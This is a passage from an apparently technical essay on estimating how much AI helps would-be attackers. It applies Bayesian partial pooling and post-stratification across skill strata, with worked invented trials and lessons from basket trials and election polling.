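Cancer researchers have studied the same problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer that share a genetic mutation. Each type is a "basket", and *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* cites a trial with 10 baskets of 4 to 26 patients each. Pooling all patients assumes that the drug works equally well against every cancer with the mutation, which can be badly wrong. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* notes that 42% of patients with one kind of lung cancer responded to vemurafenib, but that the drug worked much less well against some other cancers with the same mutation.

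Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) write in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that partial pooling, which they call borrowing, makes estimates more precise and real effects easier to detect, but can bias the estimates and raise error rates.

A calculation for uplift shows both sides. It uses four strata, each with about as many participants as the novice group in the invented trial, so each raw log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.5. The true log odds ratio is 1 (an odds ratio of 2.7) in strata where AI helps, and τ is 0.5. The table gives the chance that the analysis assigns at least a 95% probability to AI helping people in the fourth stratum.

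| Where AI really helps | Separate analysis | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5% | 2.5% |
| In the other three strata only | 5% | 20% |
| In all four strata | 64% | 86% |
| In the fourth stratum only | 64% | 47% |

Pooling reduces both false alarms and missed effects when the strata are alike, but increases both when the fourth stratum differs from the rest. Researchers running basket trials focus on the 20% false alarm rate, since doctors do not want to give patients a drug that only works for other cancers. For misuse, the 47% rate of missed effects is arguably more worrying, because a trial could miss uplift that only skilled attackers get.

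Calibration can reduce either false alarms or missed uplift, but at the expense of the other. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* recommends simulating a trial many times and adjusting the decision rule until its error rates are acceptable. In the example above, raising the threshold from 95% to about 99% lowers the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. It also lowers the chance of detecting uplift that occurs only in the fourth stratum from 47% to 19%. Even when AI helps everyone, pooling then detects uplift 60% of the time, slightly less often than a separate analysis. An assessor who fears missed uplift more than false alarms should lower the threshold instead.

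Error rates also depend on how many strata an analyst examines. *Basket trials in oncology* distinguishes the chance of wrongly approving a drug for one type of cancer from the chance of wrongly approving it for at least one type when it works against none. If AI helps nobody, four independent uplift tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

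The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released draft guidance on such analyses in January 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by October. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the draft, includes borrowing from earlier trials and borrowing between populations within a trial among its examples. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), a commentary on the draft, reports that it mainly asks drug companies to state their criteria for success explicitly, justify their priors (especially those that bring in outside information), make their computations open to review, and work out before the trial how often the design would give wrong answers. None of this requires a census of attackers or a large sample, so evaluators of AI uplift could adopt it now. They would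 need to decide which wrong answers matter most, because the FDA is mainly concerned with drugs that do not work.

### Checking how much the prior matters

A prior predictive check tests priors before the analyst sees any results. The analyst draws values from the priors, simulates trials with them and judges whether the simulated results are believable. For example, an analyst might choose a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 for a stratum's baseline log-odds, believing it to be neutral. Under this prior, fewer than 1% or more than 99% of people succeed without AI in 65% of simulated strata, which nobody designing a trial expects. With a standard deviation of 1.5, this happens in 0.2% of simulated strata.

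The same check can help set the scale for τ, which few people can judge directly. An analyst can ask how often a stratum's odds ratio should differ from the typical one by more than a factor of ten. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 implies that this happens in 20% of strata, a half-normal with the same scale implies 4%, and a half-normal with a scale of 0.5 implies 0.3%. Biosecurity or hacking experts could discuss these percentages without knowing statistics. A prior copied from another field can fail this check. Gelman's half-Cauchy scale of 25 suited test points, but in log-odds it would put half the probability on values of τ for which strata typically differ by factors of billions.

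After the trial, power-scaling measures how much the estimates depend on the prior and on the likelihood (the probability of the data under each possible parameter value). The method, described in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021), raises one of the two to a power slightly above or below 1 and checks how much the estimates move. A power above 1 strengthens the component it is applied to, which for the likelihood is roughly like having more participants.

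Raising a half-normal prior to the power α divides its scale by √α, so a power of 4, much larger than the method would use, reduces a scale of 1 to 0.5. The upper end of the specialists' interval then falls from 14 to 7.4, as the table of priors showed. Doubling the participants in the three observed strata, with τ held at 0.5, would only reduce the standard deviation of the specialists' estimate from 0.72 to 0.66. Because the estimate changes a lot with the prior and little with the data, it mostly reflects the prior.

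A result that passes this test may still depend heavily on the prior. The power-scaling paper cautions that finding no sensitivity means only that this kind of change did not reveal any. Raising a normal prior to a power changes its width but not its centre, so the test cannot show what would happen if an analyst replaced a sceptical prior with a precautionary one. Finding that out requires refitting the model with the precautionary prior.

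Choosing the prior that best predicts the trial data is of limited help. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow*, compared an ordinary prior with an autoregressive one in simulated surveys. Leave-one-out scores, the kind Active Site used to compare its models, usually identified the prior that predicted individual answers better. But the scores often differed even when both priors gave equally good estimates for the whole population, because individual errors tended to cancel out in the average. These scores provide no guidance for an empty stratum, which has no outcomes to leave out.

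Gelman recommends treating any weak or neutral prior as provisional. If the posterior looks unreasonable, the analyst must know something that the prior omitted, and should add it. This is sound advice for a researcher with no stake in the result, but in a misuse assessment it would let a developer revise the prior whenever the estimated uplift seemed too high. The priors, and the conditions for changing them, should therefore be public before the trial starts.

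## Post-stratification without a census of attackers

The model now estimates uplift for every stratum, including the specialists nobody recruited, but someone deciding whether to release an AI system usually wants one figure for attackers as a whole. Post-stratification produces that figure by averaging the stratum estimates, weighted by each stratum's share of the population frame. There is no census of attackers, so the analyst has to build the frame from threat reports and expert judgement.

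### The average for the invented trial

The formula adds up one term per stratum:

average uplift = sum over strata of [share of attackers × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)]

The table applies it to the invented trial of 120 people, using the partially pooled uplifts with τ at 0.5. The success rates without AI, which rise with skill, are assumed, and the attacker shares are also invented.

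| Stratum | Share of trial | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 67% | 30% | 20% | 36.4% | 16.4 | 1.82 |
| Some training | 27% | 40% | 35% | 52.2% | 17.2 | 1.49 |
| Professionals | 7% | 20% | 55% | 67.0% | 12.0 | 1.22 |
| Specialists | 0% | 10% | 70% | 82.2% | 12.2 | 1.17 |
| All attackers | – | 100% | 38.0% | 53.4% | 15.4 | 1.41 |

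For novices, a 20% success rate is −1.39 in log-odds. Adding their pooled uplift of 0.83 gives −0.56, which converts back to 36.4%. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the bottom row gives the average of each success column, weighted by the shares of attackers.

The average uplift is 15.4 percentage points, compared with 16.3 if the analyst weights the strata by their shares of the trial. Reweighting makes little difference because the four strata's uplifts all lie between 12.0 and 17.2 points, so no set of shares can push the average outside that range. The average also depends on the assumed baselines, since the same odds ratios would give different uplifts in points at other baseline rates.

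Fitting a Bayesian model usually produces several thousand posterior draws, each a complete set of plausible values for all the unknowns. In a full analysis, the analyst uses each draw to compute the success rate with and without AI in every stratum, averages each rate across strata, weighted by their shares, and takes the difference or the ratio. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in average uplift. In the invented trial, with the baselines held fixed, the 95% interval for average uplift runs from about −4 to +33 points.

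The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of post-stratification for surveys that simulates an answer for every member of the population in each draw. This hardly changes the average in a population of millions, but a population of attackers may be tiny. If ten attackers each made one attempt with a 53% chance of success, anywhere from two to eight could plausibly succeed, even if the model's estimates were exactly right.

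### Why the risk ratio is 1.41 and not 1.50

The correct risk ratio for the whole population is 1.41 (53.4% divided by 38.0%). If 1,000 attackers each made one attempt, 380 would succeed without AI and 534 with it, which is 1.41 times as many. Averaging the four strata's risk ratios, weighted by the same shares, gives 1.50, which does not correspond to any count of successes.

Averaging the ratios by attacker share gives the wrong overall ratio because the effect of a stratum's ratio on the total depends on how many successes the stratum has without AI. Novices have the largest ratio and are 30% of attackers, but they account for only 60 of the 380 successes without AI, or 16%. Weighting the ratios by shares of those successes gives 1.41 again. The risk difference doesn't have this problem because averaging the stratum differences by attacker share always gives the overall difference.

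### What could stand in for a census

The closest published substitutes for a frame are quantitative risk models, which estimate how many attackers there are and how often they attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. It classifies attackers on a RAND scale of operational capacity, which runs from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). OC2 corresponds to one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 to about ten professionals with up to $1 million.

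One of the nine models concerns OC3 groups that extort small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. To count these groups, Murray and colleagues started from an estimated 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operator. They assumed that:

- about 200 of the 700 are ten-person groups;
- 40% of those groups, or 80, attack companies of the right size;
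- 40% of these, or 32, both encrypt the victim's data and threaten to publish it;
- 29% of these, or about 10, break in through a software vulnerability.

More extreme assumptions gave a low estimate of 1 group and a high estimate of 40. Some of the fractions come from industry reports and others are guesses. One cybersecurity expert reviewed the model.

A range this wide puts almost no limit on the shares. If each of two strata had between 1 and 40 attackers, the first stratum's share could be anything from 2% to 98%. The counts from the nine models also cannot simply go into one frame, because each is for a different kind of attack. The ratio of ransomware groups to phishing gangs would not give the shares of any one population.

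The first step of the ransomware count is more useful because it divides a single population. Murray and colleagues assumed that the 700 affiliates comprise 200 ten-person groups and 500 groups of one or two people. The larger groups make up 29% of attackers when counted by group, but about two thirds (roughly 2,000 of 3,000) when counted by person. Uplift trials usually measure individuals, so an analyst has to decide whether to count a ten-person group once or ten times, and whether a group's uplift resembles that of any one member.

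Structured questioning of experts can make such estimates less arbitrary. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask each expert for a best guess and a plausible range, let the experts discuss their answers, and then collect revised estimates. To test whether expert review catches mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who disputed all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and only probabilities, and numbers of attackers appear to be harder to judge. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on the ransomware scenario, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities.

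Human experts helped estimate AI's effect in only that scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate several experts. Where they could compare the two, the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the same caution should apply to shares calculated from those numbers. There is even less evidence for biological attacks, because so few have happened. The lack of recent attacks helps set an upper limit on the estimated risk, but it leaves almost no cases to sort into strata.

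Even if we knew exactly what share of attackers falls in each stratum, post-stratification would correct only the mix of strata. Kawano and colleagues describe a further assumption, transportability, which requires the relationship between traits and outcomes in the sample to hold in the target population. A self-selected online survey at least includes members of the population it describes, whereas an uplift trial probably includes no attackers. We therefore have to assume that attackers would, on average, have the same outcomes as volunteers with the same recorded traits.

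### Uncertain shares

Treating guessed shares as exact makes the final interval too narrow. Marbach (2026) points out in *Bounding MrP* that political scientists who use survey data to fill gaps in a frame usually ignore the uncertainty this adds. For attackers, every share is a guess, so the calculation should include their uncertainty.

A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to include uncertainty about the shares. It generates sets of shares that add up to 100%, and it takes one positive number for each stratum. Each stratum's average share is its number divided by the total, and a larger total keeps the generated shares closer to those averages. The numbers 3, 4, 2 and 1 give the average shares in the table, with roughly the certainty that a random sample of ten attackers would provide. The 95% range is then 7% to 60% for the novices' share and 0.3% to 34% for the specialists' share.

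For each posterior draw of the success rates, the analyst draws a new set of shares and uses them as weights to average the rates. The two draws are independent because a trial of volunteers contains no information about how common each kind of attacker is. For the same reason, the trial does not change the distribution of the shares, and a larger trial would not either.

In the invented trial, the large uncertainty in these shares widens the interval for average uplift by only about 3%, because the uncertainty about uplift within each stratum is much larger. Uncertainty in the shares matters more for the average success rate without AI, which now has a standard deviation of 5 points around 38%. It would widen the uplift interval more if uplift differed sharply between strata, or if the uplift estimates within strata were precise.

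A single Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty around one central guess, so it represents outright disagreement between experts poorly. Suppose one threat analyst thinks most attackers are novices and another thinks most are professionals. Averaging their guesses describes a population that neither believes in. Instead, each draw can use the shares from one expert picked at random, which keeps both views in the result. Murray and colleagues combine their experts this way, taking all the numbers for one simulated outcome from a single expert.

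### When only separate totals are known

A frame needs the share of every combination of traits, but analysts may only be able to estimate a separate total for each trait. They might judge that 30% of attackers are skilled and 40% are well funded without knowing how many are both. Pollsters often fill this gap by assuming that the traits are independent, which would make 12% both skilled and well funded. They can also take the share of each combination from a survey and adjust those shares to fit the totals, a method called raking. No survey of attackers can supply those shares, and independence is implausible because well-funded attackers can pay for skill.

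Marbach proposes reporting the lowest and highest averages consistent with the totals instead of guessing. If 30% of attackers have one trait and 40% have the other, the share with both can be anything from 0% to 30%. The table shows what this implies for average uplift, in percentage points, under two invented patterns.

| Attackers | Skill and funding add up | Skill and funding reinforce each other |
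|---|---|---|
| Neither skilled nor funded | 10 | 10 |
| Funded only | 14 | 14 |
| Skilled only | 18 | 18 |
| Both | 22 | 40 |
| Average uplift | 14.0 | 14.0 to 19.4 |

The average depends heavily on how often the two traits occur in the same people if their effects reinforce each other, but not if the effects add up, because each trait then contributes the same amount whoever has it. Assuming the traits are independent would give an average of 16.2 points, without showing that the possible averages span more than 5 points.

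With more traits, an analyst finds the lowest and highest averages by solving two linear programming problems for each posterior draw. These find the shares that make a weighted sum as small or as large as possible while still matching the totals. Marbach reports the range from the average lower bound to the average upper bound, and a wider range that contains 95% of the intervals from the individual draws. The wider range combines uncertainty about the estimates with ignorance about the shares.

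Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons, where the census recorded age, gender and education together but not party. The party totals came from vote shares. The bounds were narrow compared with the differences between cantons, partly because the model had no interactions between party and the other traits. Adding those interactions widened the bounds substantially. An interaction between skill and money would also widen the bounds in an uplift model. Even without interactions in log-odds, the bounds would have some width, because effects that add up in log-odds do not add up exactly in percentage points.

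Partial knowledge narrows the bounds. If threat analysts agree that at least half of skilled attackers are well funded, the range in the second column becomes 16.7 to 19.4. They can also assign a zero share to impossible combinations, such as amateurs with a state's weapons laboratory, whereas assuming independence would give every combination a positive share.

The bounds have three limits for this use:

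- They take the totals as known, and for attackers the totals are also guesses. An analyst can draw new totals for each posterior draw, as with uncertain shares. Totals for single traits always fit together, but tables that cover overlapping sets of traits may contradict each other, in which case no set of shares satisfies them all.
- They apply to averages and differences between averages. The risk ratio divides one average by another that depends on the same unknown shares, so it needs a modified calculation.
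- They do not indicate which value inside the range is most plausible. Marbach warns against treating the midpoint as a natural default, but accepts that one end alone may be defensible as a worst case. For misuse, that would be the upper end.

### Attackers, attempts or harm

Even with an agreed count of attackers, an analyst has to choose what to average over. Weighting by attackers gives the uplift for a typical attacker, while weighting by attempts gives the uplift for a typical attack. Weighting by the harm each attempt would do if it succeeded shows how much AI adds to expected harm.

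The table compares the three for the invented trial. It assumes that novices and people with some training each make one attempt a year, professionals two, and specialists four. It also assumes that a successful attack does 1 unit of harm for a novice, 2 for someone with some training, 10 for a professional and 100 for a specialist.

| Weighted by | Novices | Some training | Professionals | Specialists | Average uplift (points) | Ratio with AI to without |
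|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 15.4 | 1.41 |
| Attempts | 20% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 14.3 | 1.31 |
| Harm at stake | 1% | 2% | 9% | 89% | 12.3 | 1.18 |

The last row matters most to a risk assessor, and it depends almost entirely on people who were not in the trial. Specialists account for 88% of the additional harm from AI. The 95% interval for their uplift runs from about −17 to +25 points, and the harm-weighted average is nearly as uncertain. Weighting by number of attackers produces a narrower interval because it gives most of the weight to strata with less harmful attacks.

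Whether to estimate the number of successful attacks or the chance of at least one also depends on the kind of attack. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, each group makes about 200 attempts a year, each with a 6.4% chance of technical success. Such a group is almost certain to succeed at least once a year without AI, so AI can hardly raise that probability, but it can raise the number of successes. For a weapon meant to cause mass deaths, a single success may be the outcome to prevent, so the chance that an attacker ever succeeds is more informative.

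The methodology paper estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately because AI can change both, by making attacks more tempting and by making them faster. In the ransomware model, based on estimates from the language model playing experts, the most likely number of groups rises from 10 without AI to 12 with the AI of late 2025 and 18 with AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. These differences are small compared with the original range of 1 to 40. Across the nine models, the estimated number of attacks grew most in an amateur phishing scenario and an OC2 data-theft scenario, which suggests that AI could shift the mix towards less capable attackers.

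Such a shift can make the uplift in average success look smaller while the danger grows. Suppose that AI doubles the number of novices in the population of 1,000 attackers and leaves the other strata unchanged. Without AI, 380 of 1,000 attackers succeed; with it, 644 of 1,300 do. The number of successes rises by 69%, but the average success rate rises only from 38% to 50%, less than the 15.4-point uplift for a fixed population. Analysts should therefore hold the shares fixed when calculating uplift and report any change in the number of attackers separately.

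### Publishing the stratum estimates

Experts will disagree about every set of shares, so a published average is useful mainly to readers who accept the shares behind it. If the developer also publishes the success rates with and without AI in each stratum, readers can apply their own shares. Someone who worries only about professionals and specialists, in a 30:70 mix, can calculate an average uplift of 12.1 points from the first table. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing detailed figures, despite their uncertainty, lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

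Readers can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if average uplift exceeded 15 points. If the ratio between the two less skilled strata and the ratio between the two more skilled strata stay as they are in the table, the average exceeds 15 points when the less skilled strata make up more than about 61% of attackers. A threat analyst who could not give exact shares for all four strata may still be able to judge whether the combined share of the two less skilled strata is above 61%.

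Separate estimates and intervals for the four strata are not enough to calculate the uncertainty in the average uplift. The strata borrow from the same common mean, so if the estimate for novices is too high, the one for specialists probably is too. A reader who treated the four as independent would calculate a standard deviation of about 7 points for the average uplift instead of about 10. Publishing the posterior draws solves this, because each draw contains jointly drawn values for all the strata. With four strata and two arms, each draw is eight numbers, so a few thousand draws fit in a small spreadsheet.

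## How the method has performed where it could be checked

Pollsters can check MRP estimates of a candidate's support in each state or constituency against the election results, but uplift researchers have no equivalent check. Political scientists have also tested the method by using part of a large dataset to predict the rest, and statisticians have tested it on simulated populations where they know the true values.

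### Opinion in US states

Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, compared MRP with disaggregation, which splits a national survey by state and averages the answers in each. Using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and polls from the 1988 presidential election, they treated part of the data as each state's true opinion, then drew smaller samples from the rest and checked how close each method came. Both worked well under good conditions, but MRP had smaller errors overall, especially in small samples. MRP gave reasonable state estimates from one national poll of about 1,400 people, although a poll of that size averages 28 people per state and includes two or three from Wyoming.

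Later work mostly supported this. Warshaw and Rodden (2010) extended MRP to congressional and state senate districts on six issues. Caughey and Warshaw (2019) write that MRP and related methods perform well on samples of a few thousand people and predict held-out data better than disaggregation does.

In 2013 Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tested MRP on more survey questions than earlier studies had, using samples the size of ordinary national polls, and found that its accuracy varied widely from question to question. It did well where opinion differed a lot between states and where known facts about each state predicted those differences. Lax and Phillips welcomed the result in *Mister P* (2013), saying that they had stressed the need for a good model since 2009. Buttice and Highton replied in *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification* by asking how confident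 someone with a single survey of 1,500 or 3,000 people should be in the state estimates.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because MRP can beat disaggregation on average over many questions and still do badly on a particular one. A researcher with one survey can't easily tell whether MRP is doing well on the question at hand, and a risk assessor with one uplift trial has the same problem.

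Buttice and Highton's conditions can be expressed in terms of τ. Suppose that uplift varies between strata with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and that a skill score explains 90% of the variance. The typical error in predicting an empty stratum would then be about 0.16, even if the trial measured everything else perfectly. If the score explained only 10%, the error would be 0.47, so using the score would hardly help. A pollster with 50 states can estimate how much a predictor explains, but a trial team with three strata mostly has to assume it.

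### Election forecasts from unrepresentative samples

Before the 2012 US presidential election, Wei Wang and colleagues polled Xbox users. Of the respondents, 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. After MRP, the estimates agreed with those from large conventional polls.

This study is the most encouraging precedent for using volunteers to learn about a very different population, but two features made that possible. The sample included around 350,000 people, so even groups that rarely play console games had some respondents. The model also included each person's party and 2008 vote, which predict a vote far better than age or sex. An older woman who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 probably voted more like a young male Obama voter than her age and sex would suggest. Uplift trials have no trait that predicts uplift as well as a previous vote predicts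 the next one.

In the 2017 UK general election, the pollster YouGov applied MRP to about 50,000 interviews a week, or roughly 80 for each constituency in Great Britain. Its final central estimate gave the Conservatives 302 seats, short of a majority, when many other pollsters expected them to win one. They won 317, also short of a majority. The model named the right winner in 93% of constituencies, but predicting that every party would hold its seats would have been right in 89%, because only 70 of the 650 seats changed hands. YouGov's estimate of the national total was more impressive, because that total depended on the seats that did change.

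By the 2024 election, several British pollsters were publishing MRP forecasts. Three of the forecasts appeared on the same day, about two weeks before the vote.

| Forecast published on 19 June 2024 | Labour seats | Conservative seats |
|---|---|---|
| More in Common | 406 | 155 |
| YouGov | 425 | 108 |
| Savanta | 516 | 53 |
| Result on 4 July | 411 | 121 |

Forecasts from the same day differed by 110 Labour seats, which any movement in opinion over those two weeks can't explain. All three pollsters had thousands of respondents and used the same census and previous election results, so the gap must have come from their samples and modelling choices. Readers could compare the three forecasts and, on election night, see which was furthest off. With an uplift estimate from a single developer's model, they would have no other estimate to compare it with and no outcome to check it against.

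### When the model lacks the trait that drove selection

The Xbox model could correct its sample because it included the traits that mattered. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens when one is missing. They treated 1.48 million census survey records from California as a whole population, in which 60.3% of people had means-tested public health coverage, and estimated that share in each of 281 areas. In each of 100 runs, they simulated a self-selected sample of about 74,000 people by making each person's chance of appearing depend on income. Their MRP model included age, race, sex and area, but not income.

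They set the strength of selection to match the errors found in real online surveys, covering good, average and worst cases. To show how much information remained, they calculated how large a perfectly random sample would need to be to match the accuracy of the unadjusted overall average.

| Selection | Bias of the unadjusted average | Equivalent random sample | Typical MRP error for an area | 95% intervals containing the truth |
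|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | −3 points | about 255 people | 3.5 points | 77% |
| Typical | −6 points | about 64 people | 5.5 points | 32% |
| Extreme | −19 points | about 7 people | 17.5 points | 0% |

With typical selection, the average of 74,000 volunteers was no more accurate than the average of 64 randomly chosen people. MRP's errors for individual areas were still modest, but about two thirds of its intervals missed the true value because the large sample made them narrow and the model did not account for the missing income variable. A multilevel model fitted to a random sample of about 7,300 people had a typical error of 5.7 points, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

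Weighting the same volunteers without a multilevel model of the outcome gave typical errors of 4.1, 6.1 and 18.3 points. MRP reduced these by less than a point in each setting. The quality of the sample affected the error far more than the choice between the two methods.

An uplift trial has some protection that these surveys lacked. If volunteers are simply more careful than attackers, both arms are more careful, and much of the effect cancels out when the analyst compares them. The bias in uplift comes from traits that change how much AI helps. But the trial lacks the exact population counts that Kawano and colleagues had for every combination of age, race, sex and area. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) write in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* that there is little room for correction when researchers have only the sample and no population figures, as can happen with migrants.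 Attackers are clearly such a case.

### A simulated trial with a known effect

The most relevant test of MRP estimated treatment effects rather than opinions. Gao and colleagues simulated a school trial 100 times, with about 12,000 students in each run, and compared their version of MRP with five other methods. The intervention raised grades by an average of 0.126 points on a scale with a maximum of 4.33. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effect, in grade points, for MRP and for an ordinary regression fitted only to the students in each group.

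| Group | Expected students in the sample | Regression on the group alone | MRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | about 12,000 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| White students in high-achieving schools with few minority students | 890 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Asian students in the same schools | 110 | 0.109 | 0.034 |

MRP and the regression are almost equally accurate for the whole population. For the 110 Asian students, the regression's typical error is nearly as large as the average effect, and MRP reduces that error by more than two thirds. This is the pattern partial pooling should produce, and it is good evidence that MRP can work for treatment effects.

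MRP's intervals were also reliable, containing the true effect in 94% to 99% of runs across the small groups. Pooling does not guarantee such coverage, because a machine-learning method based on decision trees also pulled small groups towards the average but, with its default settings, pulled them too far. Its estimates for Asian students varied little from run to run but were consistently wrong, and its intervals contained the true effect in only 21 of 100 runs. An assessor who saw only one of these runs would have had a precise estimate and no sign that it was wrong.

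Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect in each of the 11,221 schools, although each run sampled only about 70. MRP did much worse at this. Its estimates clustered around five values, one for each type of school defined by achievement and share of minority students, while the true effects varied more widely. Gao and colleagues suggest that richer information about students' previous grades might help. But some of the variation could never have been predicted, because the simulation gave each school a random deviation with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, about a third of the average effect. For a school that wasn't sampled, the model could only give the average for schools of its type.

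Even this failure came in a fairly easy case. The simulation drew schools from all five types, so each unsampled school had sampled schools like it, whereas the invented uplift trial sampled no specialists. The simulated sample was also representative of the population, and students' previous grades strongly predicted the outcome. Gao and colleagues' results therefore support using MRP for thin strata but provide little evidence about unsampled types such as specialists.

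### Why leave-one-out scores can mislead

If success depends on having the right variables, an analyst needs a way to choose them. The leave-one-out scores that Active Site used are an obvious candidate. Kuh and colleagues compared priors and also tested whether these scores identify the sets of variables that give good population estimates after post-stratification.

One simulation study generated 100 populations of 10,000 people and drew an unrepresentative sample of 1,000 from each. Each person had four traits. One strongly affected both the person's answer and their chance of being sampled, another affected only the answer, a third affected only the chance of being sampled, and the last had little effect on either. The researchers fitted 15 models, one for every combination of traits, and compared each model's leave-one-out score with its real accuracy.

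For predicting individuals in the sample, the leave-one-out scores were excellent, with a correlation of −0.98 between score and error (higher scores are better). For estimating the population average, the correlation weakened to −0.53, or −0.69 when the researchers weighted the scores to match the population. Both versions correctly favoured models with the two traits that affect answers and put the irrelevant models last. Models with the trait that affected both answers and selection, but without the one that affected only answers, estimated the population average almost as well as the full model. Unweighted leave-one-out mistakenly ranked them slightly below models with only the second trait.

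This happens because leave-one-out scores a trait by how well it predicts the answers of people in the sample, regardless of whether it affects who joined. Omitting a trait that affects only answers makes individual predictions worse, but many of the errors cancel in the average, whereas omitting one that also affects who joined biases the average.

This is a serious problem for uplift trials because volunteers hardly vary in the traits that separate them from attackers. Suppose AI helps people more when they are willing to spend months on a task, and almost no volunteers are. Adding that trait to the model would barely improve its predictions for volunteers, so leave-one-out would give an analyst little reason to keep it. A team should choose such traits based on what threat analysts know about attackers, and keep them even if they barely improve the leave-one-out score.

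The best model also depended on which group Kuh and colleagues were estimating. A model that left out the trait affecting only people's answers estimated the population average adequately but did much worse for groups defined by that trait. The model that best estimates the overall average may therefore not be the best for an assessor concerned mainly with one stratum. Kuh and colleagues think comparisons with high-quality outside surveys and known truths may still be the best way to check MRP, but uplift researchers have neither for attackers.

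### What carries over to a trial of 150 people

A trial of 150 people contains far less information than a poll. If 1,500 poll respondents split evenly on a question, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.05. Suppose that 7% of 75 people succeed at a hard task without AI, and 14% of another 75 succeed with it. Those rates amount to about 5 successes in one arm and 10 in the other, and the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.56. To measure uplift as precisely as the poll measures opinion, the trial would need nearly 18,000 people.

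MRP also requires an estimate of how uplift differs between strata, which is harder to measure than uplift itself. If the same 150 people divide equally into a less skilled and a more skilled half, with the same success rates in both, the standard error of the difference between the two log odds ratios is 1.12, twice that of the overall estimate. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two odds ratios then runs from one-ninth of the estimate to nine times the estimate. Halving that standard error would take four times as many people.

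Surveys also had many more groups. Lax and Phillips had 50 states, the UK pollsters more than 600 constituencies, and Gao and colleagues about 70 schools per run. Their models could therefore estimate τ from the data rather than relying mostly on the prior.

Uplift estimates can't be checked against a later result the way election estimates can. If a developer's estimate for specialists is wrong, the first evidence might be an attack. Even that would be hard to interpret, because a single success would not show how many attempts failed or whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

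As in the surveys, partial pooling reduces error in uplift trials for groups with only a few participants, and the traits included in the model limit how good the estimates can be. The surveys' accuracy figures do not apply to the trials, because the survey samples were at least ten times larger and the model had strong predictors for the survey questions.

### Pooled estimates compared with raw ones

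The case for using MRP anyway is that people will draw conclusions about subgroups whether or not anyone fits a model. If a team published the raw results of the invented trial, someone would read the professionals' row as evidence that AI hinders them. With τ set to 0.5, the partially pooled log odds ratio for the eight professionals has a typical error of 0.45 if their true uplift is the same as everyone else's, compared with 1.53 for the raw one. The pooled estimate stays more accurate unless the professionals' true odds ratio differs from the others' by a factor of about six or more.

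A factor of six is possible but would be surprising, and an analyst who expected it should have used a larger τ. The case for pooling is strong for strata with a few participants. It holds even in a small trial, because raw estimates get worse faster than pooled ones as the sample shrinks.

The case against MRP concerns the strata with no participants, where its success against disaggregation is irrelevant because there is no raw estimate to compare with MRP's. The software reports the specialists' figure in the same units and with the same kind of interval as the novices' figure, so a reader could easily take both for measurements. A reader could also take the interval for a full account of the uncertainty, but it covers only the uncertainty that the model includes. In Kawano and colleagues' worst setting, all the intervals were computed correctly, but none contained the true value.

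Defenders of MRP can answer that an assessor has to say something about specialists, and that the assumptions are at least visible in a model to readers who examine it. Many readers will see only the result, though. A threat analyst who says "I think specialists gain about as much as professionals, but nobody has tested it" conveys the same judgement with less risk of confusion. For empty strata, MRP's main advantage over that sentence is that the analyst has to quantify the doubt. The number is useful only if the team has tested how the model behaves when its assumptions are wrong.

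### Checks a trial team could run

One check is to hide a stratum that the team recruited, fit the model to the others, and see whether the hidden stratum's result falls inside the predicted range. The range has to allow for chance in that result as well as uncertainty about the stratum's true uplift. The table shows the results of this check for each stratum in the invented trial, with τ set to 0.5.

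| Hidden stratum | Predicted odds ratio | 95% range for the observed odds ratio | Observed odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1.4 | 0.18 to 11 | 2.67 |
| Some training | 1.9 | 0.22 to 16 | 2.14 |
| Professionals | 2.4 | 0.09 to 68 | 0.33 |

The model passes all three checks, but they were so weak that it was unlikely to fail any of them. The professionals' odds ratio is on the opposite side of 1 from the prediction and still falls within the predicted range, because a stratum with four people in each arm could produce almost any result. Recruiting 40 professionals per arm would make the check only somewhat stricter, since the observed odds ratio would still have to differ from the prediction by a factor of nearly six to fall outside the range.

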